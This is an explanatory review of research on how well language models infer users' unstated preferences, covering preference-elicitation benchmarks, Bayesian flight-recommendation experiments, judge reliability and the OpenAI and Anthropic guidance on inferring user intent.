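# How Well Language Models Infer Unstated User Preferences from Few Signals or Across Many Attributes

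## What it is to infer a preference that nobody has stated

People usually leave out part of what they want when they ask an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude for help. Someone looking for a hotel may not mention a price, and someone who needs help with a proof may not say how much algebra they remember. The large language model behind the assistant has to infer the rest from the conversation or ask. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how well models do this. They broadly find that models partly succeed, and do worse when they have little evidence or must account for many different preferences at once.

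An example from Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, shows why inferring unstated preferences matters. Two people ask, "I have a headache, what should I do?" One is pregnant and must avoid ibuprofen, a common painkiller that can harm a fetus. The other is a marathon runner who has a race tomorrow and wants fast relief, so ibuprofen is the right choice. In the example, the pregnant woman does not know that ibuprofen is dangerous for her, so she cannot solve the problem by writing a fuller request.

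Each of them has a latent preference, which is something a user wants that bears on the task and that the user has not stated. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) also use "latent" for wishes the user is not conscious of. A cue is any evidence about such a preference, whether a remark, a choice, a correction or an answer to a question. The pregnancy is a fact about the user, and the preference for a remedy that is safe for the child follows from it. Much of the work of inferring preferences is in getting from a fact to a wish in this way.

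### Four abilities under one name

Researchers and companies tend to call all of this "personalization", but the word covers at least four abilities, and a model can have one and lack another.

Suppose the pregnant woman asks her question and the assistant immediately recommends ibuprofen, water and rest. It has failed to notice that it was missing information. A more careful assistant notices, but asks whether she would like a short answer or a detailed one, which hardly matters here. This second mistake is a failure of elicitation, which means finding out preferences by asking questions or showing options.

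Now suppose the assistant asks whether she already takes any medicines, and she replies that she takes only folic acid and a prenatal vitamin. She has not mentioned ibuprofen or said that she is pregnant, but her reply is a strong cue that she is. An assistant that takes it only as a sign that drug interactions are unlikely has failed at inference. An assistant that congratulates her on the pregnancy but lists ibuprofen among the options three paragraphs later has inferred the preference but failed to apply it.

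The user sees a bad answer in all of these cases, so a single "personalization" score is little help to a developer deciding what to fix. If she mentioned the pregnancy a month ago, the assistant also has to retrieve that remark before it can infer anything from it, and a failed retrieval is easy to mistake for a failed inference.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark, or standardized test, for this kind of task, describes a similar chain of steps: a model must identify what information about the user it lacks, elicit it through questions, and adapt its reasoning and response. Inference is not a separate step. When the model asks about the right thing, the user in the test supplies the preference, so the model mostly has to infer which things are worth asking about and how much each of them counts. Bose and colleagues, a team with several of the same members,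 make inference central in their method, Pep, which also predicts preferences it never asked about. Both teams use the same family of tasks, but a good or bad result means something different in each paper.

### Sparse cues and sparse preferences

An attribute is one respect in which a response or an item can suit a user, such as price, tone or technical detail. A preference profile lists the attributes that a user cares about in a task, with the preferred value and the weight of each. Li and colleagues write it as a set of triples (θ, v, w) of attribute, value and weight, with weights that add up to 1. The pregnant woman's profile might include medication safety, with the value "nothing that could harm the child" and a weight of 0.7, and tone, with the value "reassuring" and a weight of 0.3. A response gets a grade of up to 5 on each attribute, and its overall score is the weighted sum of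 the grades.

With these invented weights, a kindly worded reply that recommends ibuprofen might score 1 for safety and 5 for tone, for a total of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. A curt reply that names a safe painkiller, graded 5 and 2, totals 4.1. The safe reply correctly ranks higher, though it is a little uncomfortable that a kind tone can raise a dangerous answer's score at all.

A preference profile describes a person in a particular task. In an example from Li and colleagues, Alice wants precise medical terminology when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she has a medical emergency herself. A model may therefore misjudge what she wants in one situation if it relies on what it learned about her in another.

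Preferences are sparse when only a few of many possible attributes matter to the user. Bose and colleagues count 20 to 30 attributes that could matter for a single task. In the headache example, these include urgency, clinical detail, emotional tone, earlier treatments and a preference for holistic or conventional medicine. Each user in the benchmark cares about two to four of them, but this range may not hold for real people because the users are invented and the researchers had filtered out the most common and the rarest attributes.

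Cues are sparse when there are few of them or when they fit several preferences equally well, which is separate from whether the preferences themselves are sparse. The headache question on its own is an extreme case of sparse cues, since the pregnant woman and the runner could both ask it in the same words. A runner who has spent ten messages on tomorrow's start time and his last week of training has sparse preferences but has given plenty of cues to them. Someone who has firm opinions about every detail of a wedding for 200 guests, but has told the assistant only that it should be "nice", has many preferences and has given few cues. Tsaknakis and colleagues cover both kinds of difficulty when they write that models struggle where cues are "sparse or multi-dimensional".

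Having many attributes can make a "multi-dimensional" task hard in two ways. If many attributes *could* matter, the model has to search for the ones that do. Suppose three of 25 possible attributes matter to a user. There are 2,300 ways to choose three attributes from 25, even before considering which value the user prefers on each. Five questions about attributes picked at random would miss all three about half the time and find all three in about one of every 230 conversations.

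If many attributes do matter, the model has to get all of them right together. If failures are independent, a model that satisfies any one preference 80% of the time will satisfy three at once only 51% of the time. So we should expect the success rate to fall as the number of preferences grows, even if the model handles each one as well as before.

### Beliefs before and after a cue

Statisticians describe this kind of inference with probabilities. The prior is what one believes about a user before seeing a cue, and the posterior is what one believes after seeing it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of seeing the cue if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

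Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people who ask an assistant about a headache are pregnant, and that when the assistant asks what medicines they take, 60% of the pregnant people and 0.5% of the others mention a prenatal vitamin. If someone mentions one, the probability that she is pregnant rises from 2% to about 71%. If she instead said that she was tired, and tiredness were equally common in both groups, the probability would stay at 2%. An ambiguous cue fits the rival possibilities equally well, so the posterior is the same as the prior.

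Information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. Suppose eight equally common kinds of people ask the headache question, and four of them have some medical reason to avoid ibuprofen. A yes-or-no question about such reasons leaves four kinds, whatever the answer. Halving the possibilities gains one bit of information, and three questions that each halve what is left will identify one kind out of the eight. A question to which only one kind would answer yes gains less, 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, which leaves seven kinds.

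A user's answer to a good question can also be evidence about preferences the question didn't cover. Bose and colleagues point out that a user who worries about the safety of a medicine probably wants reassurance more than clinical depth, so an answer about safety is also evidence about the tone the user prefers. Pep uses this kind of correlation between preferences.

Information gain, however, does not account for harm. If two in a hundred users are pregnant, the question "Are you pregnant?" can yield at most 0.14 bits, so a system that ranked its questions by information gain alone would put it near the bottom of the list. A pharmacist would ask it early because a wrong guess could do serious harm. The headache example is persuasive largely because of that harm, which the usual mathematics of question selection leaves out.

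### How researchers test for it

Scoring an inference requires knowing the right answer, and real users' unstated preferences are hard to obtain. Researchers therefore mostly simulate the user with a language model, which they give a list of hidden preferences and instruct to answer as a person who holds them. The model under test talks to this simulated user and writes a response. A judge, usually another language model, then decides whether the response satisfies the hidden preferences. In *PrefDisco*, the judge grades each attribute, while in the work of Tsaknakis and colleagues it passes a response only if every preference is met.

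Both teams use a passive user, who answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing, so the model has to uncover preferences itself. This is harder than many ordinary conversations, where people reveal preferences without being asked, and Tsaknakis and colleagues call it "in some sense worst case".

The simulated user makes the task too easy in another respect. A simulated pregnant woman whose list of needs contains "avoid ibuprofen" can say so when the assistant asks whether there are any medicines she should not take, but the real woman in the example does not know this. A simulation that works from a written list will therefore tend to overrate a model that merely asks about needs that real users cannot articulate.

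Most of these tests use a cold start, a conversation in which the model has no earlier record of the user. Bose and colleagues argue that cold starts are more common than the term suggests, because even someone with a long history of coding questions is effectively new to the model when they first ask about a headache.

Researchers compare conditions to find out which ability failed. *PrefDisco* includes a baseline, in which the model answers without personalization, and an oracle condition, in which the model receives the evidence or the preferences that it would otherwise have to find. If an assistant is told in writing that the user wants nothing that could harm her pregnancy, and still recommends ibuprofen, it failed to apply the preference. If it passes that test but fails when given the transcript of a well-run interview that mentions her prenatal vitamin, it failed to infer the preference.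 If it handles the transcript well and fails only when it has to run the interview itself, it asked poor questions. Few studies run all of these conditions, and without the transcript condition it is difficult to tell poor questions from poor inference.

Another measure, adaptivity, is how often a different answer from the user leads to a different next question. An assistant that asks the runner and the pregnant woman the same five questions in the same order, whatever they reply, has an adaptivity of zero. It may still give both of them a good answer if those five questions happen to be the right ones.

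### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and these documents address unstated wishes. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the latest version of its document.

That version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In the accompanying post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks for models that understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model may predict what a user would choose on reflection, but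 it must not treat that prediction as a choice the user has already made.

A model can infer an unstated preference, ask about it, or state an assumption, and OpenAI has examples of each. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who once told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later wants a chocolate fondant, the model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should infer that the old instruction does not apply and ask nothing. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user comparing job offers. The model may rely on a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

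OpenAI rules out some inferences. A model should not slant its account of a contested question to match its guess about what the user wants to hear; the user has to ask explicitly for a partisan view.

The preference for asking when a wrong guess would do damage predates the 2026 text. OpenAI (2025) had already told its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, giving the example of an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. Neither version seems to give a rule for cases where it is unclear whether to ask or guess. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, and the cupcake example supports his complaint.

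Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) divides what a user wants into different kinds. Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally, so a request for "a word that means happy" may call for several words. Final goals are the aims behind the request. Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed, for example, presumably wants the whole program to work. Background desiderata are implicit standards, such as not switching to another programming language halfway through. Under the constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what the user wants, avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

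Anthropic adds that users might not mention background desiderata even if asked to spell out their goals. If that is right, a model can learn some preferences only by inferring them, even if it asks better questions.

Neither company's guidance settles the headache case by itself. The question is clearly worded, but the assistant lacks a fact about the person asking. It could ask for that fact. It could also state its assumption, recommend ibuprofen for fast relief "unless you are pregnant", and name a safer alternative, which would serve both users without inferring anything about either. This approach is hard to improve on for one attribute with two values. With 20 or 30 attributes, the answer would have too many conditions to be useful, and some attributes cannot be handled this way at all, because one reply cannot be both brief for the runner and thorough for somebody else.

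## The benchmark behind the claim

A benchmark that Tsaknakis and colleagues published in October 2025 is the source of the claim that models partly infer what users want but struggle when cues are sparse or multi-dimensional. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two models that anyone can download, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four are small and were about a year old or older when the study appeared, so the success rates reflect models from 2024. Today's leading assistants might do much better.

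### One run, step by step

In one example, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, plays a user who is going to Mumbai, asks for restaurant recommendations, and has one hidden preference: "I avoid spicy foods." The assistant under test receives the request but not the preference, and is told that it has at most ten turns.

In each turn, the assistant asks one question, and the user answers truthfully and briefly. The assistant then writes a full set of recommendations based on everything it has learned so far, but does so outside the conversation, so the user never sees them. GPT-4o, now acting as the judge, decides whether the recommendations satisfy every hidden preference. If they do, the run stops and counts as a success. Otherwise the assistant asks another question. If no set of recommendations has passed after ten turns, the run counts as a failure.

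The benchmark uses this procedure for three tasks. In 20 Questions, the user has an object in mind and replies only "yes", "no" or "not applicable". The assistant names its best guess after every question, for up to 20 turns. In question answering, the user has one to three preferences and wants advice about medical care, personal finance, a pet, shopping or restaurants on a trip. In summarization, the assistant summarizes a news story, a Wikipedia article, a science paper or a patent for someone with two or three preferences about the summary. The last two tasks allow ten turns each.

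Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) designed the questions in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* so that a generic answer would probably violate the user's preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues reused their code for the question-answering task. In one of the original examples, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The Mumbai question works the same way, because an ordinary list of good restaurants there would include plenty of spicy food. An assistant that learns nothing about the user should therefore fail, which is what a test of discovery needs. Because the questions were chosen this way, a success rate of 40% does not mean that the assistant would disappoint 60% of real users.

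The samples are small. Each topic has 20 objects, 10 users or 15 texts, and the researchers ran every case three times. In question answering, a single user who always succeeds or always fails moves the success rate by ten percentage points. The published error margins seem to reflect only the variation between the three runs, not the possibility that another ten users would have been easier or harder.

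### Guessing an object

In 20 Questions, the assistant looks for a hidden object that plays the role of a hidden preference. Tsaknakis and colleagues include the game, although it doesn't test personalization, because the assistant can do this search without also having to write a good answer. The objects are animals, fruits, landmarks, sports and kinds of weather. The assistant is given the object's topic in one condition and has to work that out too in the other.

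The table gives the percentage of games that each model won, first with the topic known and then with the topic unknown.

| Topic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 90 → 83 | 93 → 97 | 75 → 58 | 83 → 78 |
| Fruit | 90 → 7 | 93 → 20 | 75 → 40 | 65 → 45 |
| Landmarks | 93 → 18 | 93 → 13 | 78 → 47 | 80 → 20 |
| Sports | 95 → 30 | 75 → 23 | 62 → 40 | 80 → 7 |
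| Weather | 92 → 55 | 95 → 57 | 65 → 52 | 68 → 12 |

The average success rate across all models and topics falls from 82% to 40% when the assistant does not know the topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate on fruit falls from 90% to 7%. Some drop is expected because there are far more objects than fruits.

Animals are the exception. GPT-4o-mini even rises from 93% to 97%, but that is a difference of two games in 60, so knowing the topic probably made no difference. The researchers attribute this to most assistants opening with a question such as "Is the object a living thing?", which gets them to animals quickly. Presumably they have no similar habit that leads them to sports or weather.

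The ranking of the models also changes when they aren't given the topic. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini win about 90% of games when given the topic, and Qwen comes last with 71%. Without it, Qwen comes first with 47%, ahead of GPT-4o-mini with 42% and Claude with 39%.

The number of turns suggests how Qwen did it. Tsaknakis and colleagues report the average turn at which games end, counting a lost game as 20 turns. These averages imply that Qwen needed only about five questions in the games it won on unknown landmarks, while GPT-4o-mini needed about 17. Five yes-or-no answers can separate at most 32 possibilities, so Qwen probably won many of these games by guessing famous landmarks early. The rules allow a guess after each question without penalty. The choice of objects may also have helped, because GPT-4.1 generated 20 per topic, and a language model asked for 20 landmarks will probably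 list the well-known ones.

Twenty yes-or-no answers can in principle identify one object among about a million, so the assistants had enough questions. They must have asked poor ones or drawn poor conclusions from the answers. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* by giving transcripts of finished games to different models and asking each to name the object. Stronger models named it more often from the same transcripts, so some games are lost even though the questions were good enough. Tsaknakis and colleagues did not run this test, so the cause of Claude's 7% on fruit remains unclear.

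Newer models still often lose the open version of the game, in which the topic is withheld. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, identified 54% of common animals, places and foods and 42% of general objects in this version. These numbers are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the objects are different and a guess uses up one of the 20 turns. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used secret words that could be as abstract as "belief". DeepSeek-V3.2, a very large model, won 14% of its games. A far smaller model that they had trained on the game won 34%, so training can make up for a large difference in size.

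### Looking for a restaurant in Mumbai

Tsaknakis and colleagues show the conversations that all four assistants had with the user who avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then fine or casual dining, and then dietary restrictions. The user answered the third question by saying that they avoid spicy food entirely. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked similar questions and also found the preference on its third.

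Mistral asked about cuisine, particular Indian dishes and regional cooking before asking about diet in its fourth question. Qwen asked about cuisine, regions of India, Maharashtrian dishes and festivals in Mumbai before asking about diet in its fifth. The researchers think the two smaller models became "trapped" in a narrow line of questions. They compare good questioning to pruning a tree of possible preferences, an idea they take from Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath's 1979 work on decision-making. A question about dietary restrictions cuts off large branches, while a question about Maharashtrian dishes matters only for someone whose preferences lie far along one branch.

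This is plausible, and probably good advice for anyone designing an assistant, but the delay is one or two questions in a single example, and the simulated user contributed to it. Its only hidden preference was about spice, so it had to make up its other answers, which were different each time. It told GPT-4o-mini that it especially liked Indian, Italian and Chinese food. It told Qwen that it was particularly interested in authentic Indian dishes and, when Qwen asked about regions, that it was curious about Maharashtra. Qwen's next question followed naturally from that reply. A real person who can't eat spicy food might well have mentioned it by then.

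None of the four assistants worked out the preference from indirect evidence, as they might if a user ordered a korma and sent back the pickle. As in *PrefDisco*, they only had to infer what was worth asking about, and the user then told them the preference.

### How much depends on the topic

In question answering, success depends heavily on the topic. Qwen satisfied users who had three preferences 87% of the time in medical care but only 17% of the time in shopping. All four models succeeded 87% to 100% of the time in medical care, regardless of the number of preferences. In shopping, they succeeded only 53% to 73% of the time even when the user had a single preference, so having to satisfy several preferences at once can't be the only reason shopping is difficult.

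Topics matter less in summarization. With three preferences, the average over the four models runs from 62% for patents to 76% for science papers.

Tsaknakis and colleagues describe these differences but don't test an explanation. The differences may arise because health questions come with a familiar checklist of symptoms, allergies and current medicines, while a person buying a jacket may care about almost anything. If so, the models do well where their training covered the relevant questions, and the medical result reflects knowledge of medicine more than a general ability to understand users.

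Some of these successes may be less impressive than they look, because the assistant asks one question per turn and in many of these runs can't have asked about every preference separately. When Mistral satisfied medical users with three preferences, it needed an average of only about 1.75 questions, by the same backward calculation as for Qwen's landmarks. GPT-4o-mini needed about 2.3 when its news summaries satisfied three preferences.

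This could happen in several ways. The user may have revealed two preferences in one reply. The assistant may have inferred the remaining preferences from the one it had found, which is the ability we are interested in. It may also have written a long, careful answer that happened to satisfy preferences it knew nothing about, or the judge may have wrongly passed an answer. The success rate is the same in all of these cases. A baseline with no questions would show how often a generic answer passes, but the judge sees the first answer only after the assistant has asked one question.

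### A user who speaks up

In a variant of the summarization task, Tsaknakis and colleagues replaced the passive user with an active one who sees a draft summary each turn and can either answer the assistant's question or comment on the draft.

One text is a news story about Theia, a stray dog who survived being hit by a car and buried in a field. The user wants the summary to focus on her injuries and treatment, emphasize the fundraising for her care, and give equal attention to a similar case involving a cat in Florida. An assistant seems unlikely to guess that last preference or to ask a question that quickly leads to it. The passive user said it wanted medical details, and the assistant then used its second question to ask whether those details should be clinical or empathetic in tone. The active user ignored the second question it received and asked for more about the fundraising.

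| Text | Model | Passive user | Active user |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 78% | 98% |
| News | GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67% | 80% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 98% |
| Patents | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80% | 96% |
| Patents | GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 100% |

The average rises from 73% to 95%. The researchers conclude that most models can write a well-personalized summary once the preferences are stated, so the main obstacle in this task seems to be finding them. The numbers fit that conclusion, but the active user also checks the assistant's work in addition to volunteering preferences. If a draft leaves out the fundraising, the user can ask for it again, so a model that applies preferences badly will still tend to succeed.

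Tsaknakis and colleagues regard the active user as largely impractical, because real people rarely stay that engaged or know their own preferences that well. This seems too strong for ordinary use, where people routinely tell an assistant to shorten a draft or put back something it left out. Most real users probably fall between the two simulated ones, which would put these models' success rates between the two columns.

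### Where 32% and 98% come from

The study's most quoted result is a success rate of 32% to 98%, depending on task complexity, topic and the number of hidden attributes. Tsaknakis and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at these figures, and neither matches the best or worst result of any single model.

Averaging the four models' success rates reproduces both numbers. In medical care with one preference, the models succeed 100%, 100%, 97% and 93% of the time, an average of 97.5%. In shopping with three preferences, they succeed 50%, 27%, 17% and 33% of the time, an average of 31.75%. The study does not show this calculation, which is reconstructed from the published results, but it is probably right because both averages match.

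The range therefore covers only the two personalization tasks. In 20 Questions with the topic unknown, the average is about 25% for both landmarks and sports, below the supposed minimum. Individual models score from 7%, for Claude on fruit and Mistral on sports, both with the topic unknown, to 100%, for several models in medical care.

The two ends of the "32% to 98%" range are averages over the same four models, so the range is not the gap between bad models and good ones. The difference comes from the topic and the number of preferences. Since both change, we can't tell from this comparison how much the number of preferences matters by itself.

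### What went wrong in the failures

Tsaknakis and colleagues sort the errors in question answering into four types, which are easiest to see with the Mumbai example.

- **Elicitation error:** the assistant never finds the preference, perhaps because it keeps asking about regional cuisines.
- **Reinforcement error:** the assistant learns that the user avoids spicy food, then neglects or contradicts this later in the conversation, for instance by asking which hot curries they would like to try.
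- **Omission error:** the assistant has identified the preference, but its recommendations ignore it.
- **Dilution error:** the recommendations respect the preference only in part, so that most of the restaurants are mild but one is famous for its chili.

Reinforcement and dilution errors were the most frequent, which means the models mostly failed by forgetting or only partly applying preferences they had already inferred. These errors would annoy a user, but they are not failures of inference. The researchers write that models often recognize preferences but fail to preserve them or act on them consistently, which is hard to reconcile with their broader statement that models struggle when cues are sparse.

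Mistral's conversation about Mumbai seems to contain an example. The user said on the fourth turn that they avoid spicy food, but the conversation continued to a fifth. A run stops as soon as an answer passes, so the judge must have rejected the recommendations Mistral wrote after the user stated this preference.

Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar when users stated their preferences. In their test on travel restaurants, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, respected the stated preference only 7% of the time after ten turns of unrelated conversation. Adding one sentence that reminded it to consider the user's preferences raised this to 91%. The model could evidently find and use the preference, but usually didn't without a reminder.

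Tsaknakis and colleagues give no counts for the four error types, so "most frequent" could mean that reinforcement and dilution make up 90% of the errors or that they narrowly outnumber the others. The balance may also differ between topics. In shopping, where models often failed with even one preference, failures to ask the right question could be much more common than they are overall.

The error analysis also suggests a different cause of failure from the experiment with active users, where revealing the preferences solved most of the problem. The findings could both be true, because the tasks were different and the active user could correct an assistant that forgot something, while the passive user never saw the answers. An oracle condition, with the preferences written into the request, would show how much each kind of failure matters.

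### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o judges success in the benchmark. To check its judgments, Tsaknakis and colleagues asked three newer Claude models whether the judge had followed its instructions in the question-answering task, and took a majority vote. GPT-4o had followed them in 74% of conversations, compared with 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 11% for Mistral when they served as judge.

The researchers take this as confirmation that GPT-4o was the right choice. It was clearly the best of the three, but the check found a problem in about one conversation in four. The error rate per verdict may still be low, because a conversation contains a verdict for every turn. If a typical conversation has five verdicts, a judge that gets each one right 94% of the time will get all five right in about 73% of conversations. The 74% figure also doesn't show whether the mistakes were wrong passes or wrong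 failures, which matters more. The check relies on language models to assess a language model, whereas Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of their own judge's verdicts by hand and found an error rate of 5%.

The direction of the judge's mistakes matters because a run stops at the first success. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer, the assistant usually gets another chance on the next turn, but if it wrongly passes a bad one, the run ends and counts as a success. Suppose the judge passes 5% of bad answers. An assistant that never writes a good answer would then still succeed in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of its ten-turn runs.

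The rate of wrong passes can't be that high everywhere. Qwen succeeded in only 17% of its runs on shopping with three preferences. Even if the judge were wrong about all of those successes, the rate would be about 2% per turn, though 30 runs are too few to estimate it precisely. This objection therefore casts little doubt on the worst results in the benchmark. It applies more to high success rates, especially where a preference is so vague that a judge could reasonably see it in almost any sensible answer.

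Even with a perfect judge, the assistant could pass by luck, because it gets up to ten attempts and needs only one to succeed. It might recommend five unsuitable sets of restaurants and then happen on a suitable one. When Auzina and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 20 Questions, it won 14% of single games but found 47% of the secret words when any win in eight games counted. The effect in the benchmark could be much smaller, because its attempts are turns in one conversation rather than separate games. Still, the benchmark's success rate measures whether any of several answers would have satisfied the user, while someone who asks for a restaurant normally gets one answer and has to decide whether to trust it.

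With the stopping rule, the assistant also does not have to decide when it has enough information to stop asking, which it would have to do in real use.

### Whether the cues were ever sparse

The benchmark directly tests the "multi-dimensional" part of the claim by varying the number of preferences, and success generally falls as that number rises. It has no equally direct test of sparse cues, because the simulated user always answers truthfully and no condition limits how much it says or makes its answers fit several preferences equally well.

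Three comparisons come close to isolating the effect of sparse cues. Hiding the topic in 20 Questions lowers success sharply, but it removes knowledge the assistant had at the start and makes the search larger, while the assistant can still ask 20 questions and get a truthful reply to each. Comparing topics in question answering changes the users, requests and preferences all at once. The study's best evidence that sparse cues are a problem is that success is lower with the passive user, who supplies fewer cues than the active one. But the active user also reviews drafts, and a passive user will give plenty of cues to an assistant that asks good questions.

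In this benchmark, then, the assistant is partly responsible for how few cues it gets. Qwen had learned nothing about spice after four turns because it had asked about regions and festivals. To test the effect of sparse cues directly, researchers could give the assistant a fixed set of the user's remarks instead of letting it ask questions. They could keep the user and the preferences the same, provide two remarks in one condition and eight in another, and measure how much of the preference profile the assistant gets right.

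## Learning from few or ambiguous signals

We can call an assistant bad at learning from a few cues only if we know how much it could have learned from them. Bayes' rule gives an exact answer when there are only a few possibilities, so a small invented example can serve as a standard for the experiments.

### What two choices reveal

Suppose a user choosing a flight cares most about either price, duration or the number of stops. The assistant doesn't know which, so it gives each a probability of one third. The user then chooses among three flights. There is a 0.8 probability that they pick the one that is best on the attribute they care about most, and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two, because people are sometimes careless or have other reasons.

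The user first chooses a flight that is the cheapest and has the fewest stops, but isn't the shortest. Someone who cares about price would choose it with probability 0.8, and so would someone who cares about stops. Someone who cares about duration would choose it with probability 0.1. The three possibilities were equally likely at first, so the posterior for price is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1), or 47%. The posterior is the same for stops, and 6% for duration.

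The user's second choice is again the cheapest flight, but this time one of the two rejected flights has the fewest stops and the other is the shortest. The assistant multiplies the probability for price by 0.8 and the probabilities for stops and duration by 0.1 each, then rescales all three to sum to 1.

| | Price | Stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After choosing a flight that is cheapest and has the fewest stops | 47% | 47% | 6% |
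| After also choosing a flight that is only the cheapest | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The second choice answers most of the question because only one attribute explains it. The first choice has two good explanations, and the assistant can't distinguish between them. If the first flight had been the best on all three attributes, the assistant would have learned nothing from that choice.

Repeating the same kind of choice doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the user chose ten flights that were each both the cheapest and the one with the fewest stops, price and stops would still be tied at 50% each. Real flights also differ in airline, airport, departure time and baggage allowance. The chosen flight will often be better than the alternatives in several of these ways, so a single choice is weak evidence about any one of them.

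The example also shows the upper limit on an assistant's accuracy. If each flight in the next round is the best on one attribute, the best available recommendation would match the user's choice 33% of the time before any cue, 43% after the first choice and 71% after the second. An assistant that knew the user cared about price would still be right only 80% of the time.

An assistant can fall short of this standard in two opposite ways. It learns too little from a cue if, after the second choice, it still recommends flights with few stops as readily as cheap ones. It reads too much into a cue if it decides after the first choice that the user must be on a tight budget. The same assistant can make both errors by holding on to an early guess about the user and ignoring their later choices.

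### A test with flights

In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) gave Google's open Gemma 2 models a similar task. The models did not improve as they saw more of the user's choices. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) extended the test to eight models in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

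The user in this test is a formula rather than a language model, so no judge is needed. For each of four features (departure time, duration, number of stops and price), the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or no preference. This gives 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

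The models are compared with a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. The table shows how often each assistant recommended the right flight. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
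| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Five of the eight models gained three percentage points or less from four more choices. But Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the people did, so even in 2024 at least one language model could learn from a user's choices.

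In these results, the models' main weakness seems to be that they gain little from additional evidence, rather than that they do especially badly when cues are sparse. Gemma 2 9B was 21 points behind the Bayesian Assistant after one choice and 44 points behind after five, and the gap widened for every other model too. Some of this widening is unavoidable, because even a perfect assistant can't do very well after one choice, which leaves less room to fall behind. But when Qiu and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B 30 rounds instead of five, it still scored 37%.

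Unlike Tsaknakis and colleagues, they also tested ambiguity directly, by selecting sets of flights according to how much the user's choice would reveal. The Bayesian Assistant was almost perfect after five highly informative choices, while the original Gemma did no better with informative choices than with uninformative ones.

People also fell well short of the Bayesian Assistant. The 720 participants, recruited online, each advised one of 48 users and tended to use simple rules, such as recommending the cheapest flight. One user strongly preferred early departures, weakly preferred short flights and didn't care about price. In two of three example rounds, the flight this user wanted was also the cheapest, so price could explain those choices. In the other, the user wanted a 6:00 AM flight for $370, but 60% of participants recommended a $280 flight that left at 10:00 PM.

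### Knowing a preference and using it

A model can also fail the flight task after correctly inferring what the user wants, because it still has to choose among three flights by weighing four features of each. Qiu and colleagues separated inference from choice by asking each model to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, for example from strongly preferring cheap flights to strongly preferring expensive ones. A program then calculated which flight those ratings implied.

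This raised accuracy from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B, from 42% to 50% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had evidently inferred something about the user that they did not use in their own recommendations. But they were still far below 81%, so they had also missed a lot about the user.

In an oracle condition, the researchers gave Gemma 2 9B the Bayesian Assistant's written conclusions about the user. Gemma's own recommendations were right only 38% of the time, barely better than without those conclusions. Accuracy was 62% when a program calculated recommendations from Gemma's ratings of the user's preferences. Gemma therefore lost information even when it only had to repeat the conclusions it was given, although presenting the preferences more clearly might have helped.

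A low score on the flight task can't measure inference alone, at least for this model, because it would probably have scored about 37% even if it had inferred everything perfectly.

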